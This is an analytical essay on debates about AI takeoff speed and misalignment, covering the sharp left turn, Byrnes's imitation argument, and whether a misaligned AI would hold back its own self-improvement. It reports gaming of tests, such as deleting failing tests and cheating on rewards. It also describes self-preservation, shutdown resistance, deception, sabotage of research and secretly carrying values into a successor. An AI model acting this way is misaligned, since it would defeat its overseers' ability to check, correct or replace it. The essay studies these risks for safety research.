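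Yudkowsky then pointed out that Anthropic's model Sonnet was already sometimes deleting the tests its code failed instead of fixing the code. He asked why there was no worldwide halt if people were going to stop and find a real solution whenever their methods failed. Shlegeris answered that he was discussing what careful people could learn from gradual progress, and that actual companies would probably be much more reckless. He also noted that many people had predicted this kind of cheating years earlier. The example supports both of them, since it shows that weak systems can reveal misalignment before it is dangerous and that companies don't stop when it happens.

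### Does the argument need a fast takeoff?

The same dispute arose over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president. In her Asterisk magazine review, *More Was Possible*, Collier complained that everything else in the book depends on an intelligence explosion, which gets only two sentences in the introduction. She argued that if progress is continuous, people will have more than one chance to get alignment right. In a short review, MacAskill made the related criticism that the book implicitly assumes a future break in AI progress.

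Max Harms, who works at MIRI, replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* doesn't need an intelligence explosion. In the book's main scenario, the AI can't improve itself much, and it defeats humanity before it becomes vastly superintelligent. Yudkowsky and Soares chose this scenario to show that their argument works without a fast takeoff. They also allow that thousands of AI systems might wait for a day when they could win together.

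The book also allows that some people may see warning signs. In one passage, officials argue about whether to let an AI build a smarter successor. Even if the cautious side wins, foreign spies eventually steal a copy of the AI, and more reckless people run it. If this scenario is realistic, a country could use its extra time well and still suffer from somebody else's mistake.

Harms compares the situation to an asteroid heading for Earth, with time for only one attempt to deflect it. Existing spacecraft and past experience would be useful, but if the attempt failed, nobody could try again. He thinks Collier confuses having time to practise with having several real attempts. People may learn something from a weaker AI that tries to take over and fails, but they don't gain experience with one that can succeed.

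Harms is right about this, and his point answers Collier's claim that gradual progress gives people more than one chance, but not her more general worry. People with one chance to stop an asteroid would much rather have ten years than ten days to practice on smaller rocks, and Harms himself says that going slowly helps and that governments should make companies do it. So the case for *some* risk from misaligned AI doesn't depend on a fast takeoff. Near-certain disaster is much harder to argue for without one, because anyone arguing for it has to explain why years of practice would barely improve the odds.

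### AI as an ordinary technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think people will have far more than a few years. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI methods can improve quickly while it takes decades for companies to build products with them and for those products to spread through the economy. Factory owners, for instance, needed decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they had to redesign their factories around them.

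Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are most dangerous. A hospital won't let an AI choose treatments just because it did well in a laboratory. The AI will first have to perform well on less important work, where people will find many of its faults. This view is similar to LeCun's, but it relies less on the skill of engineers and more on the caution of their customers.

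Yudkowsky also thinks that regulation and habit will keep AI from changing the economy quickly. But he concludes that people will get no economic warning before the world ends, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI won't be used for anything important until people have good reason to trust it. Which conclusion is right depends on whether an AI could do enormous harm even if no one outside the company that built it had adopted it.

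Narayanan and Kapoor seem right about most work. An AI can't harm a hospital's treatment of its patients if the hospital doesn't use it. AI research is the obvious exception. A company that builds an AI can immediately set it to work on the next one, without waiting for a regulator, a customer or a redesigned factory. If a fast takeoff happens, it will probably begin in AI research, because the delays that protect other fields are shortest there.

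## 2022 to 2025: Arguments that one change in AI would bring both

In 2008 Yudkowsky suggested that programmers who didn't understand intelligence might be surprised both by how fast an AI progressed and by the goals it ended up with. Two later writers trace both dangers to a change in the AI itself. If either is right, fast takeoff and misalignment have a common cause.

### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares argues that an AI's abilities will carry over to new situations better than its good behaviour will. He expects some team to eventually train an AI whose abilities reach far beyond anything it practised, and which masters physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world more or less alone. He thinks the training that seemed to have given it good goals will stop working at the same point. He calls this the *sharp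 left turn*.

His main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favours genes that leave many copies of themselves, but apes never evolved the goal of spreading their genes. They evolved hunger and a liking for sex, which had much the same effect. Their human descendants became clever enough to understand genetic fitness but still didn't adopt it as a goal, and they invented condoms so that they could have sex without reproducing. Meanwhile, their abilities went far beyond those their ancestors had been selected for. People reached the Moon, for example, without generations of selection for skill at building rockets.

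Soares thinks abilities transfer because an AI learns the same ways of thinking accurately from many different tasks. An AI with false beliefs about physics makes bad predictions, and training corrects them. But accurate thinking is equally useful for almost any goal, so there is no similar correction towards the goals its makers want. A more capable AI may also notice that some of its trained habits, such as letting people switch it off, interfere with its other aims.

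He imagines a company, OpenMind, that trains an AI in video games. The AI lets certain characters remove it from the game, doesn't strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft, and answers moral questions well. The staff conclude that alignment was easy. Then the AI starts to generalise much more widely. It still doesn't dismiss bad news as unlikely, because that habit helps it reach its goals, but it is no longer willing to be shut down and starts deceiving people when this is useful.

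None of this requires recursive self-improvement. Humans became far more capable than other animals without being able to redesign their own brains. But that took many thousands of years, so the human example, like Yudkowsky's comparison with chimpanzees, gives little reason to expect AI to make a similar jump in weeks.

The argument is also hard to test in advance. Soares rightly points out that an AI can know what people value without valuing it, so he doesn't count good answers to moral questions as much evidence against him. He admits that people who doubt his view now may go on doubting it until it is too late. He says a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, or perhaps seeing AI pass certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn, though he can't say exactly which levels.

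### What culture explains

Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, explains the human jump differently. In most species, he says, each generation goes through billions of steps of learning, but everything it learned is lost when it dies, and only a slight change in the species' genes remains. Humans began to pass on what they had learned through culture, so knowledge could build up far faster than genes changed.

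A simple model shows how large this effect could be. If each generation discovers 100 useful facts and passes on a fraction r of everything it knows, its knowledge eventually settles at

100 / (1 − r).

With r at zero, every generation knows 100 facts. With r at 0.9 the total settles at 1,000, with r at 0.99 it settles at 10,000, and with r at 1 it never stops growing. A modest improvement in teaching can therefore greatly increase ability, even if brains stay the same.

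Pope thinks humans made this jump by removing one huge inefficiency, which they could do only once. AI training isn't perfectly efficient, but he sees no inefficiency of similar size to remove. To repeat the jump for the same reasons, developers would have to build a second learning process inside the AI, give it billions of times as much power as the first, and let it run unsupervised. Pope accepts that AI could still improve suddenly in other ways, such as by doing AI research or gathering its own training data.

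His essay won first prize in an Open Philanthropy contest, which prompted several replies. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Mowshowitz objects that explaining one event in human history doesn't make evolution useless as evidence about AI, and that the same standard would rule out most historical comparisons. A reply to Mowshowitz defends Pope with Pope's own example of EVO-Inc, an imaginary car company that uses landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers can learn nothing useful from its results, because the causes are so different. This is fair, but it leaves open whether AI has a gap like the one that culture closed.

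*We don't understand what happened with culture enough* argues that Pope's account of evolutionary history is misleading, partly because culture alone can't explain why only humans built rockets. Chimpanzees also learn to use tools from one another. Perhaps humans became just good enough at passing on knowledge for it to keep accumulating. But if a small change in human brains made this possible, what happened is closer to Soares's account than Pope suggests.

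Byrnes, who also criticised LeCun's design, raises what may be the most serious problem for Pope in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025). He says scientific progress needs people to produce and share ideas, select the good ones, and keep building on them. Pope concentrates on sharing, which language models already do well. But if a model discovers a mistake in its own knowledge during a conversation, the discovery is lost when the conversation ends unless its developers train the model on it. Similarly, in Pope's example, what a generation of animals has learned is lost when they die.

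AI may have a matching gap after all, but developers could close it suddenly or gradually. A commenter on Pope's essay points out that AI learning for itself causes a fast takeoff only if the method improves in a large, sudden leap. If it starts out worse than ordinary training and improves slowly, developers will keep using ordinary training until it catches up.

### A designer who stops watching

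Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, so he replaces it with a story in which a demigod called Ev designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to spread their genes. She gives them a powerful ability to learn, along with drives such as a taste for sugar and a dislike of pain. She tests them in Africa, finds that they behave as she hoped, and leaves. When she returns in 2025, she finds ice cream, video games, birth control and drugs that suppress the hunger she gave them.

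Ev, the designer in this story, chooses the drives directly, as AI engineers might, but still fails to foresee their effects because her humans create situations she never tested. Other writers reply that Ev should be fairly pleased, since people still have children and haven't gone extinct. Byrnes thinks this depends on exactly what she wanted. Her surprise is what matters for AI, since some surprises could be fatal.

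According to Byrnes, Pope and the AI researcher Beren Millidge hold the opposite view, that goals carry over *better* than abilities. Someone who has no idea how to make a plague can still be against making one. An AI could likewise learn what people want long before it can bring it about. This is plausible if the AI has really adopted the preference, but testing only what it says can't establish that.

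Engineers can also watch an AI much more closely than Ev watched humans. Byrnes accepts that this makes a big difference, but doubts that people can keep up with an AI that continually acquires new ideas and options. The disagreement about goals therefore depends on speed. People can tell the AI what they want in a new situation if it learns slowly enough for them to understand each discovery, but not if it makes a century of discoveries in a month.

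### From unimpressive to superintelligent

Byrnes presents his own version of the common-cause argument in two posts from June 2025. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he predicts that language models will never become superintelligent and that a "brain-like" form of AI will replace them. It wouldn't copy the brain cell by cell, but would use the same basic methods of learning and planning. The argument for a fast takeoff runs roughly as follows:

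1. The human brain proves that a very general learning method exists. One brain design invented farming, science and rockets, although it evolved for life on the savannah.
2. The core of this method must be fairly simple, because the instructions for building a brain fit into a small genome. Much of the work happens in the cortex, which repeats a similar unit about 100 million times.
3. Once researchers find the method, it will need very little computing power. Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card could train a human-level system, using less than a thousandth of the computation that went into leading language models in 2022.
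4. The new AI will look unimpressive until it is nearly finished.
5. Getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence will then take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of work, and somewhere between no time and two years.

Thirty person-years is two years' work for fifteen people. Byrnes contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid progress based on language models, in which the same advance takes millions of person-years. Only AI could supply that much labour in a short time, so the scenario needs AI to do AI research. In terms of Bostrom's equation, *AI 2027* predicts a huge increase in optimization power. Byrnes instead expects low recalcitrance, so recursive self-improvement would only shorten a takeoff that was already short.

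In the fourth step, Byrnes argues that a brain-like AI that could reach human level could also go past it, especially since its makers could enlarge it, speed it up and run many copies. A language model learns by imitating text that people wrote, which quickly gives it something like human knowledge but makes it hard to go much further. A brain-like AI would have to work everything out for itself. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but making it far better than any human takes little more.

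If he is right, most of the reassuring features of a slow takeoff would disappear. Tens of thousands of groups could afford to build the system, so governments couldn't control it by watching a few giant data centres. Its makers might reach superintelligence before they had released a product, or even used the system much themselves. People wouldn't get the years with near-human AI that Shlegeris hopes for. Byrnes thinks a careful group with a large lead and excellent secrecy might slow things down, but by months at best.

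If Christiano is right about investors, somebody should already have found such a profitable method. Byrnes admits that big overlooked breakthroughs are rare, but gives a few examples, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. His better argument is that brains work and nobody can yet explain how. That shows researchers are missing something important, but not that they will find it all at once or that a small team could finish the work in a couple of years.

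### Why imitation keeps models well behaved

*Foom & Doom 2* presents the second half of the argument. For years many AI safety researchers expected powerful AI to scheme against people, yet current language models mostly seem helpful and kind. Byrnes accepts that this kindness is usually genuine and thinks it comes from imitation.

In pretraining, the main stage of its training, a language model learns to predict what comes next in vast amounts of text. Its predictions are also its output, so if people usually answer a sad message with sympathy, the model predicts sympathy and produces it. Humans, by contrast, can predict an action without performing it. Someone watching a friend skateboard may predict the next move perfectly, but she copies it only if she wants to.

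Developers then adjust the model by reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and makes them more likely. Byrnes thinks this contributes far less to the model's abilities than pretraining does. In an example with invented numbers, a model starts with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ of producing a difficult proof. Pretraining raises this to 0.1 per cent, rewards based on people's ratings raise it to 1 per cent, and rewards for correct answers raise it to 30 per cent. Pretraining therefore doubles the probability about 156 times. The last two stages together multiply it by 300, which is only about 8 doublings, although the rise from 0.1 to 30 per cent looks impressive.

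A model learns kindness from the same text that gives it its ability. When people are kind in ordinary text, they usually aren't preparing to betray someone, so a model that imitates them mostly learns lasting kindness. For example, suppose that after pretraining 50 per cent of its tendencies are lasting kindness, 5 per cent are kindness that would turn to betrayal if the opportunity arose, and 45 per cent are rude or confused. Rewards for pleasant answers remove the rude and confused tendencies but affect both kinds of kindness equally, so lasting kindness is still ten times as common as the other kind.

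Rewards for success may change that ratio, because they favour cheating when it is the easiest way to pass a test. Byrnes cites reports that newer "reasoning" models, which were trained more with such rewards, lied and cheated more than earlier ones. He expects better tests to reduce the problem, but isn't sure that developers can eliminate it.

A brain-like AI would learn almost everything it does through rewards and planning. In Byrnes's example, it sees a man called Ahmed queueing for ice cream. It would learn that people who stand there get ice cream, and perhaps that Ahmed is sad, but neither fact by itself would give it a reason to join the queue or comfort him. It would join if it wanted ice cream, and comfort him if that helped it get something else. Most people would care about Ahmed partly because human brains have social drives. An AI would need something similar, and how to build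 it is an unsolved problem that Byrnes also finds in LeCun's design.

Rewarding good behaviour isn't enough, because an AI that does bad things without getting caught earns the same rewards as one that does nothing bad. Byrnes therefore expects a brain-like AI to treat people as complicated objects to manipulate unless researchers find a better method. He is still somewhat more hopeful than Yudkowsky, because engineers will choose the AI's drives directly and human brains show that reward-based learning can produce compassion. He guesses that the relevant part of the human design would take dozens to hundreds of lines of code, and he spends much of his research trying to work out what they are.

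The two posts describe effects of the same change, a move away from imitating people. Imitation limits how far AI can go beyond people, and it also makes AI behave like them. An AI that didn't rely on imitation would lose both the limit and most of the kindness. This is the clearest argument that fast takeoff and misalignment have a common cause, because it identifies the cause and explains how it would produce each effect.

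### Who rejects both halves

Byrnes estimates that more than 95 per cent of people working on AI safety and governance expect language models to develop smoothly into superintelligence. If they are right, they have less reason to fear either a sudden advance by a small group or an AI whose motives are nothing like a human's. A disagreement about which kind of AI will succeed can therefore look like separate disagreements about takeoff speed and misalignment.

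In a made-up example, brain-like AI has an 80 per cent chance of causing a fast takeoff and an 80 per cent chance of being misaligned, while for language models the chances are 10 and 20 per cent. Someone who is 95 per cent sure that the first powerful AI will be a language model should put fast takeoff at about 14 per cent and misalignment at 23 per cent. Someone who is 95 per cent sure it will be brain-like should put both at about 77 per cent. Their estimates differ only because they disagree about which kind of AI is coming.

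LeCun agrees with Byrnes that language models are a dead end, so he can't use their good behaviour as evidence about the AI he expects. The system he wants to build would choose actions by planning to minimise an objective function, which is the kind of design Byrnes fears. LeCun's optimism therefore has to rest on his other claims, that many groups will advance by small steps and that engineers can write good guardrails. Those claims may be right, but Byrnes's argument gives him a reason to defend them together. If planning and learning without imitation suddenly started to work very well, engineers would have less time to fix the guardrails when they were most needed.

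Part of Byrnes's argument still applies if he is wrong and language models do reach human level. He says developers will probably have got them there with much more reinforcement learning and some way of learning continually from experience. Both would weaken the influence of human text. The models might also invent brain-like AI themselves. So expecting language models to reach human level is a better reason to doubt the sudden takeoff Byrnes predicts than to doubt misalignment.

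### Would the change be sudden?

Ryan Greenblatt, who works with Shlegeris at Redwood Research, made the most detailed objections in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*. Like Christiano, he expects an inefficient version to come first, which a large company could run on a huge cluster of chips to automate much of AI research. He expects this to happen more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

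Developers could also combine the new method with imitation. Human brains don't learn directly from billions of pages of text, but an AI with brain-like learning could. This would make early versions useful sooner and spread the improvement over a longer period. Byrnes answers with a thought experiment in which a device in Alice's brain makes her repeat whatever she has heard Bob say in the same situation. He thinks the device would hinder her understanding, because she would do better to stop and ask Bob what he meant. Greenblatt replies that this is the wrong test, because engineers need only find *some* way to benefit from human data.

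Greenblatt seems to have the stronger argument. Companies have an enormous amount of human text and strong reasons to use it, and they don't have to use it as crudely as Alice's device does. If they succeed, the mixture might also keep some of the kindness that comes from imitation. Takeoff would then be slower and misalignment less likely, for the same reason. Greenblatt's objection therefore weakens both of Byrnes's conclusions but supports his claim that they depend on the same thing.

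The comparison with AlphaZero supports Byrnes less than it first seems to. Greenblatt estimates that a program like AlphaZero would need 30 to 300 times as much computation to go from skilled human play to far beyond the best human. A company with spare data centres could supply that quickly, but a small group with one graphics card would need longer.

Another commenter questioned whether the core is simple. Even a small genome could hold, say, twenty separate innovations, each hard to discover. Evolution found the brain by small steps, so each innovation was probably useful on its own, and AI might improve gradually as researchers found them. Someone else replied that a modern steam engine copied piece by piece may not work until the last piece is in place, even though engineers originally developed it step by step. Byrnes added that his claim applies only from the point when the AI does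 something impressive, and most of the pieces may already be in place by then.

That reply makes his position consistent, but it doesn't show that the last few pieces will be easy. Language models also have a fairly simple core, which Greenblatt thinks someone could explain in thirty pages, but they took years of work. One commenter complained that Byrnes offers little more than intuition to support the idea of a sudden advance by a little-known group. Byrnes had said at the start that he didn't expect to win over sceptics and only wanted to show that the story is coherent.

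Greenblatt gives about a 3 per cent chance that a small team with fewer than 32 top-end chips, or their equivalent, will take AI from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks before any better-funded group builds powerful AI. He thinks the huge investment in AI since Yudkowsky's early predictions favours a slower takeoff, but only by about two to one. Someone who was 90 per cent sure of a sudden takeoff would still be about 82 per cent sure after considering it.

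Greenblatt's other estimates complicate Byrnes's explanation of why people disagree. He gives developers only about a 30 per cent chance of reaching superintelligence basically by scaling up language models, and he says his views on speed don't depend much on whether they do. He expects takeoff to last between six months and a few years under other methods too, though the short end of that range would still be fast. So to accept the first half of Byrnes's argument, someone who doubts language models also has to believe that their replacement will arrive almost complete.

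### What changed by 2026

By early 2026, AI agents based on language models could write large pieces of software with little help. Liron Shapira, a software engineer who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, told Byrnes that he had become slightly less pessimistic because he found these agents astonishingly capable but still friendly and obedient. He asked whether they had changed Byrnes's mind too.

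It mostly hadn't. Byrnes said he would probably have been surprised by how much the models could do if someone had forced him to guess in advance. He no longer says language models will "plateau", because they could keep improving at some things without learning others, just as a chess program can keep getting better only at chess. But he still thinks there are things they will never do as well as a human brain. When Shapira pressed him for a probability of doom, he reluctantly said 90 per cent.

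He thinks the main thing they lack is the ability to keep building on their own discoveries. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a box for thousands of years, with a virtual world to explore but no new human data. He doubts they would invent science and technology from scratch, as humans did. They can hold new ideas in the text they are working with, but he thinks an AI can build whole new fields of knowledge on top of one another only if it keeps changing its *weights*, the internal numbers that store what it has learned.

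If developers find a way to let it do that, the AI will have to decide which changes to keep, and it can't rely on human text about fields that don't exist yet. Byrnes thinks it will have to keep whatever leads to good results, which over time will replace the kindness it learned from people with ruthlessness. "I think you can choose alignment or capabilities, but not both," he says. This extends his argument to language models, because in his view the change that would let them go far beyond human knowledge would also make them more dangerous.

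Byrnes believes today's models are safer because reinforcement learning still adds only a little to what they learn by imitation. He cites a study in which a model usually found the same answers without reinforcement learning if it had a thousand attempts. A thousand is about ten doublings, which is very little compared with what pretraining achieves. But he says he doesn't know what the leading companies do in private, so this evidence may not apply to their newest systems.

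Byrnes expects language models to be friendly, so friendly coding agents are weaker evidence against him than they seem. Their growing ability is more of a problem for him. In 2025 he gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that had resisted every attempt despite a million-dollar prize. If the proof announced in November 2026 holds up, a language model will have helped to solve it. Byrnes could answer that a proof builds on centuries of human mathematics, and that a sealed box would be a much harder test. That is true, but the sealed-box test would last thousands of years, so nobody can run it. A fairer test would be to let an AI change its own weights for several months while it worked in a new field, and then see whether it had become more capable and was still kind. If it was both, Byrnes's choice between alignment and capabilities would seem much less necessary.

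## 2024 to 2026: Whether a misaligned AI would hold back its own improvement

Byrnes thinks an AI that kept changing its own weights would gradually lose the kindness it had learned from people. It could lose its other goals in the same way. A misaligned AI that understood this might refuse to change itself, or to help build the more capable AI that would replace it. That would slow takeoff down, so misalignment and fast takeoff would be less likely to occur together.

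A short forum post, *If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement*, gives the simplest version of the argument. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Alignment is hard, so people build a capable AI whose goals aren't the ones they intended.
2. The AI wants to achieve its goals, so it wants any successor to share them.
3. Alignment is hard for the AI too, so it can't be sure that a more capable successor would share them.
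4. A successor with different goals could defeat the AI, just as the AI could defeat people.
5. So the AI doesn't build one until it knows how to align it.

The post concludes that a misaligned fast takeoff is very unlikely unless people build a misaligned AI that can solve alignment for itself.

### Bending and casting

The fullest defence of the argument is *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), by Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston. It considers an AI trained to make paperclips. The AI seems to have an advantage over its makers, because nobody can write down human values as a formula, but the AI's training used a formula that scored it for each paperclip. Perhaps it could train its successor on the same formula.

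Salib thinks this would fail. If the formula counts only the paperclips that the AI itself makes, a successor with its own copy will count only its own paperclips, and the two will compete for metal. The AI may also have learned to care about something other than the formula. Suppose it earned high scores by bending wire and came to value bending. A successor trained on the same formula might find that casting is more efficient and come to value casting instead. The successor would make more paperclips, but this would be a disaster for an AI that cares about bending.

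Real AI systems have learned the wrong goal in this way. In an experiment Salib describes, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so the AI learned to collect every key it could find. When the researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest.

An AI that modified itself instead of building a successor would face the same problem, because the modified system might not keep the old goals. Some readers suggested that it could save a backup first, but Salib replied that a system whose goals had changed wouldn't want to restore the backup.

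### Trusting a cleverer successor

In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied a more abstract version of this problem, in which agents build agents like themselves. They called these *tiling* agents because the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. They wanted something close to mathematical proof that the goals would survive, because small risks add up. An AI with a 99 per cent chance of keeping its goals through each round of improvement has about a 37 per cent chance of keeping them through a hundred rounds.

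An agent that acts only when it can prove that the action is safe may want to build a successor with the same rule. If the successor is smarter, the agent can't predict all its actions and check them one by one, so it has to prove in general that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, prevents this. A consistent system of reasoning can prove "if I can prove this action safe, then it is safe" only for actions that it can already prove safe. The agent therefore can't give blanket approval to a successor that reasons as powerfully as it does. It could approve one that relied on weaker assumptions, but then each generation could prove less than the one before. LessWrong's *Tiling agents* calls this the *Löbian obstacle*.

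The obstacle applies only to agents that insist on proof, so it limits real AI less than it might seem. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study agents that avoid it by reasoning with probabilities. They sketch proofs that some idealised agents would not want to rewrite themselves if the world rewards agents for what they do and not for how they think. But one of these proofs also assumes that the agent's separate decisions will fit together well, which is much of what an agent would want to know before trusting itself. So there is no general proof that an AI must distrust its successors, and no method a real AI could use to decide when to trust one.

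### Which ability comes first

Even if a successor would be dangerous, an AI might not realise it. Salib therefore asks in what order AI will gain three abilities: recognising the danger, improving itself, and aligning what it builds. An AI that recognises the danger first will wait. If it can improve itself first, it will do so until it notices the danger. If it can align its successors before it has any reason to stop, it will improve itself as far as it can.

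He expects AI to see the danger first, learn to improve itself second and solve alignment last. Most people can understand the danger well enough to follow a film about a machine turning on its makers, but few can do advanced AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that, if the AI has any say, progress will level off for a while at about human ability. That would give people a chance to solve alignment before AI does.

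Salib also answers the objection that AI will learn to align its successors before it can improve itself. Salib argues that this order is likely only if alignment is easier than improving AI. But people can already improve AI, so if alignment is easier, they should be able to solve it soon as well. This argument assumes that people and AI face the same alignment problem, which is questionable.

In an interview with Lawfare, he claims only that the danger from recursive self-improvement is "somewhat lower" than the usual story implies if AI sees the risk first. He leaves out systems that people use to improve AI but that have no picture of their own goals, since they would have no reason to hold back. He still calls these systems a serious danger.

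### Developers who can't trust their researchers

Misalignment could also slow takeoff by making people cautious. A company that doesn't trust its AI can't safely let it run the research on its successor. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind warns that a misaligned system could sabotage the research it does, and that people may find novel research hard to verify.

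The need to check an AI's work can limit the speed of research, however good the AI becomes. Suppose a project takes people 100 hours, of which they spend 20 checking the results. If AI does the other 80 hours almost instantly, the project goes five times as fast. If people suspect sabotage and spend 50 hours checking, it goes only twice as fast. A smarter AI doesn't help unless people can check its work more quickly.

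An AI that wanted to influence its successor might help build it rather than refuse. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) includes a test question in which a language model chooses between two ways of designing its successor. It can make the successor follow the official specification, even if the model's own preferences disappear, or make the successor share the model's values while appearing to follow the specification. An AI that chose the second option and carried it out well would look like a helpful researcher to its developers, who would have no reason to slow down.

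Distrust of AI may also slow safety research more than capabilities research, because people can test an AI's ability much more easily than its goals. A company could automate most of its work on making AI more capable while keeping people in charge of much of its work on making AI safe. That would make it harder to direct advanced AI labour towards safety, which Carlsmith considers crucial in *AI for AI safety*. DeepMind says it is hard to predict which kind of research AI will speed up more.

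### Reasons to go ahead anyway

Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to improve itself despite the danger. In *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on the website for their book, they argue that almost any goal is easier to achieve with greater intelligence. Salib accepts this but thinks the risk of losing the goal will usually matter more.

An AI could improve in some ways with little risk of changing its goals, such as by running on faster chips, using better tools or making copies of itself. Salib replies that building a chip factory is slow and hard to hide, that a huge increase in speed might change how an AI thinks, and that copies could become rivals. These are real difficulties, but an AI could delete each copy when it had finished its task. A thousand short-lived copies of a good researcher could still achieve a great deal.

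It may also be easier for an AI to copy its goals than for people to specify theirs, because the AI only has to keep whatever it already wants. Salib objects that an AI's real goals are spread across billions of parameters, where it can't read them. But the AI could still preserve them by making a small change to a copy of itself and testing whether the copy makes the same choices it would. One commenter on *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* adds that the training methods used to produce an AI are a good starting point for producing others like it.

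A misaligned AI could also improve itself in small steps. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* describes the hope that trustworthy AI will first build a slightly more capable successor that people can still trust, and so on up to superintelligence. An untrustworthy AI could take the same steps. LeCun claims that anyone able to build superintelligence would also give it proper safeguards. If he is right about human designers, he is probably right about a misaligned AI that designs its successor, and the safeguards would then protect the misaligned AI's goals. People who find LeCun's claim reassuring therefore can't also count on a misaligned AI being afraid to improve itself.

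Competition may make the AI gamble even if it can't align a successor reliably. Suppose it counts complete success at its goals as 1, and could achieve v in its present form if nobody interfered. A successor that shares its goals would achieve 1, and any other would achieve 0. Let s be the probability that the successor shares them, and r the probability that somebody else builds an AI that defeats it if it holds back. Building the successor is the better choice when

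s > (1 − r) × v.

If v is 0.5 and there are no rivals, the AI needs more than a 50 per cent chance that the successor will share its goals. If v is still 0.5 but r is 90 per cent, a chance above 5 per cent is enough.

For an AI inside a company, r may be high even without a race, since the company will replace it with the next model anyway. Manheim, in *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, thinks this gives an AI a reason not to help build the next model, because it would be building its own replacement. That is a good reason if refusing would save the AI. But if it will be replaced either way, it has little to lose by helping and trying to pass on some of its goals.

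Salib thinks AI systems might avoid such races more easily than people do, because there would be few of them at first and they might show one another their code. He notes that they would need to be able to understand the code. But a system that can work out a rival's intentions well enough to rely on a treaty can probably work out its successor's intentions too, so it would have much less to fear from building a successor.

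People may not give the AI a choice. Manheim points out that a company can retrain a model until it stops refusing. If each new version had a 90 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the others, the company would still have an 88 per cent chance of getting at least one that cooperated in twenty attempts. It would then use that version, so the AI that built the next generation would be the one that cared least about its successor's goals or was best at hiding what it planned those goals to be.

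Finally, a system can be misaligned without planning far ahead. One that cheats on tests to get a high score has an unintended goal, but that goal may not extend to next year. If its developers reward it for designing a better AI, it will design one. Companies already use AI for a growing part of their research, and the systems that do this work need no goal beyond their current task.

### When the brake makes misalignment less likely in a fast takeoff

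An AI with good goals also has reason to worry about its successor. A commenter on Manheim's essay describes two planning exercises in which AIs held back. In one, the AIs were all misaligned and refused to start an intelligence explosion because they didn't think they could control the result. In the other, the AI wanted humanity to flourish but refused to do further research because it didn't trust the people in charge of its company. These were games, so they are evidence only that the participants found it plausible for either kind of AI to refuse to build a successor.

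This matters because

P(M given F) = P(M) × P(F given M) / P(F).

A fast takeoff is evidence against misalignment only if misaligned AI is less likely than aligned AI to take off fast. Suppose misalignment has a probability of 50 per cent, and a fast takeoff has a probability of 40 per cent with aligned AI but 10 per cent with misaligned AI. The overall probability of a fast takeoff is then 25 per cent, and the probability of misalignment given a fast takeoff is 20 per cent. If aligned AI is equally cautious, so that both have a 10 per cent chance of taking off fast, a fast takeoff becomes less likely overall, but the probability of misalignment given one is still 50 per cent.

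Salib's argument lowers P(M given F) when two conditions hold. First, the misaligned systems that could start a takeoff have long-term goals, see that a successor might not share them, can't align it, and can enforce their refusal to build it. Second, aligned systems are more willing to go ahead, perhaps because people who shared their goals could help them check the successor. Developers' distrust of AI systems lowers P(M given F) only if they can tell which systems deserve it. If a misaligned AI passes every test, they will give it as much of the research as they would give an aligned one.

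The effect could also go the other way. An AI that wants only paperclips may find it easier to check that its successor wants the same than an AI that cares about everything people care about would. The misaligned AI would then be the first to judge it safe to improve itself, so misalignment would be more likely if takeoff were fast.

A slower takeoff isn't necessarily safe. Salib suggests that AI systems might corrupt data, add bugs and fake results to stop people from building their successors. To stop everyone permanently, they would need something close to control of the world. The AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's book gains that control without improving itself much.

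If an AI does learn to align its successors, it no longer has this reason to hold back. This solves the AI's alignment problem but not people's, because each generation can be more capable and still pursue goals that nobody intended. People might be able to copy the method if they watched closely enough, but the AI would have a strong reason to hide it.

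## 2026: What measured progress and real incidents show

For decades, people argued about takeoff and misalignment by comparing AI with chimpanzees, nuclear reactors and aeroplanes. In 2026 they had more direct evidence. AI sped up research at one or more leading companies, and AI agents broke into computer systems that nobody had asked them to enter.

### How fast AI is improving

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, produces the best-known measure of progress. This measure, the *time horizon*, is how long a human expert takes on tasks that an AI is predicted to complete half the time. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, has a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always completes about a third, always fails about a third, and sometimes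 completes the rest.

METR's figures from January 2026 imply that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates are closer to four months. A four-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by eight each year, and an 89-day doubling time by about seventeen. Both rates are very fast, but steady exponential growth isn't an explosion, which would require the doubling time to keep shrinking.

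The tasks are mostly self-contained problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can mark. The human experts know no more about the background than a new employee would, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an AI can do two hours of an experienced engineer's work. METR also warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, which makes the measure least reliable for the most capable models. It added the warning in May, when it put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on the chart.

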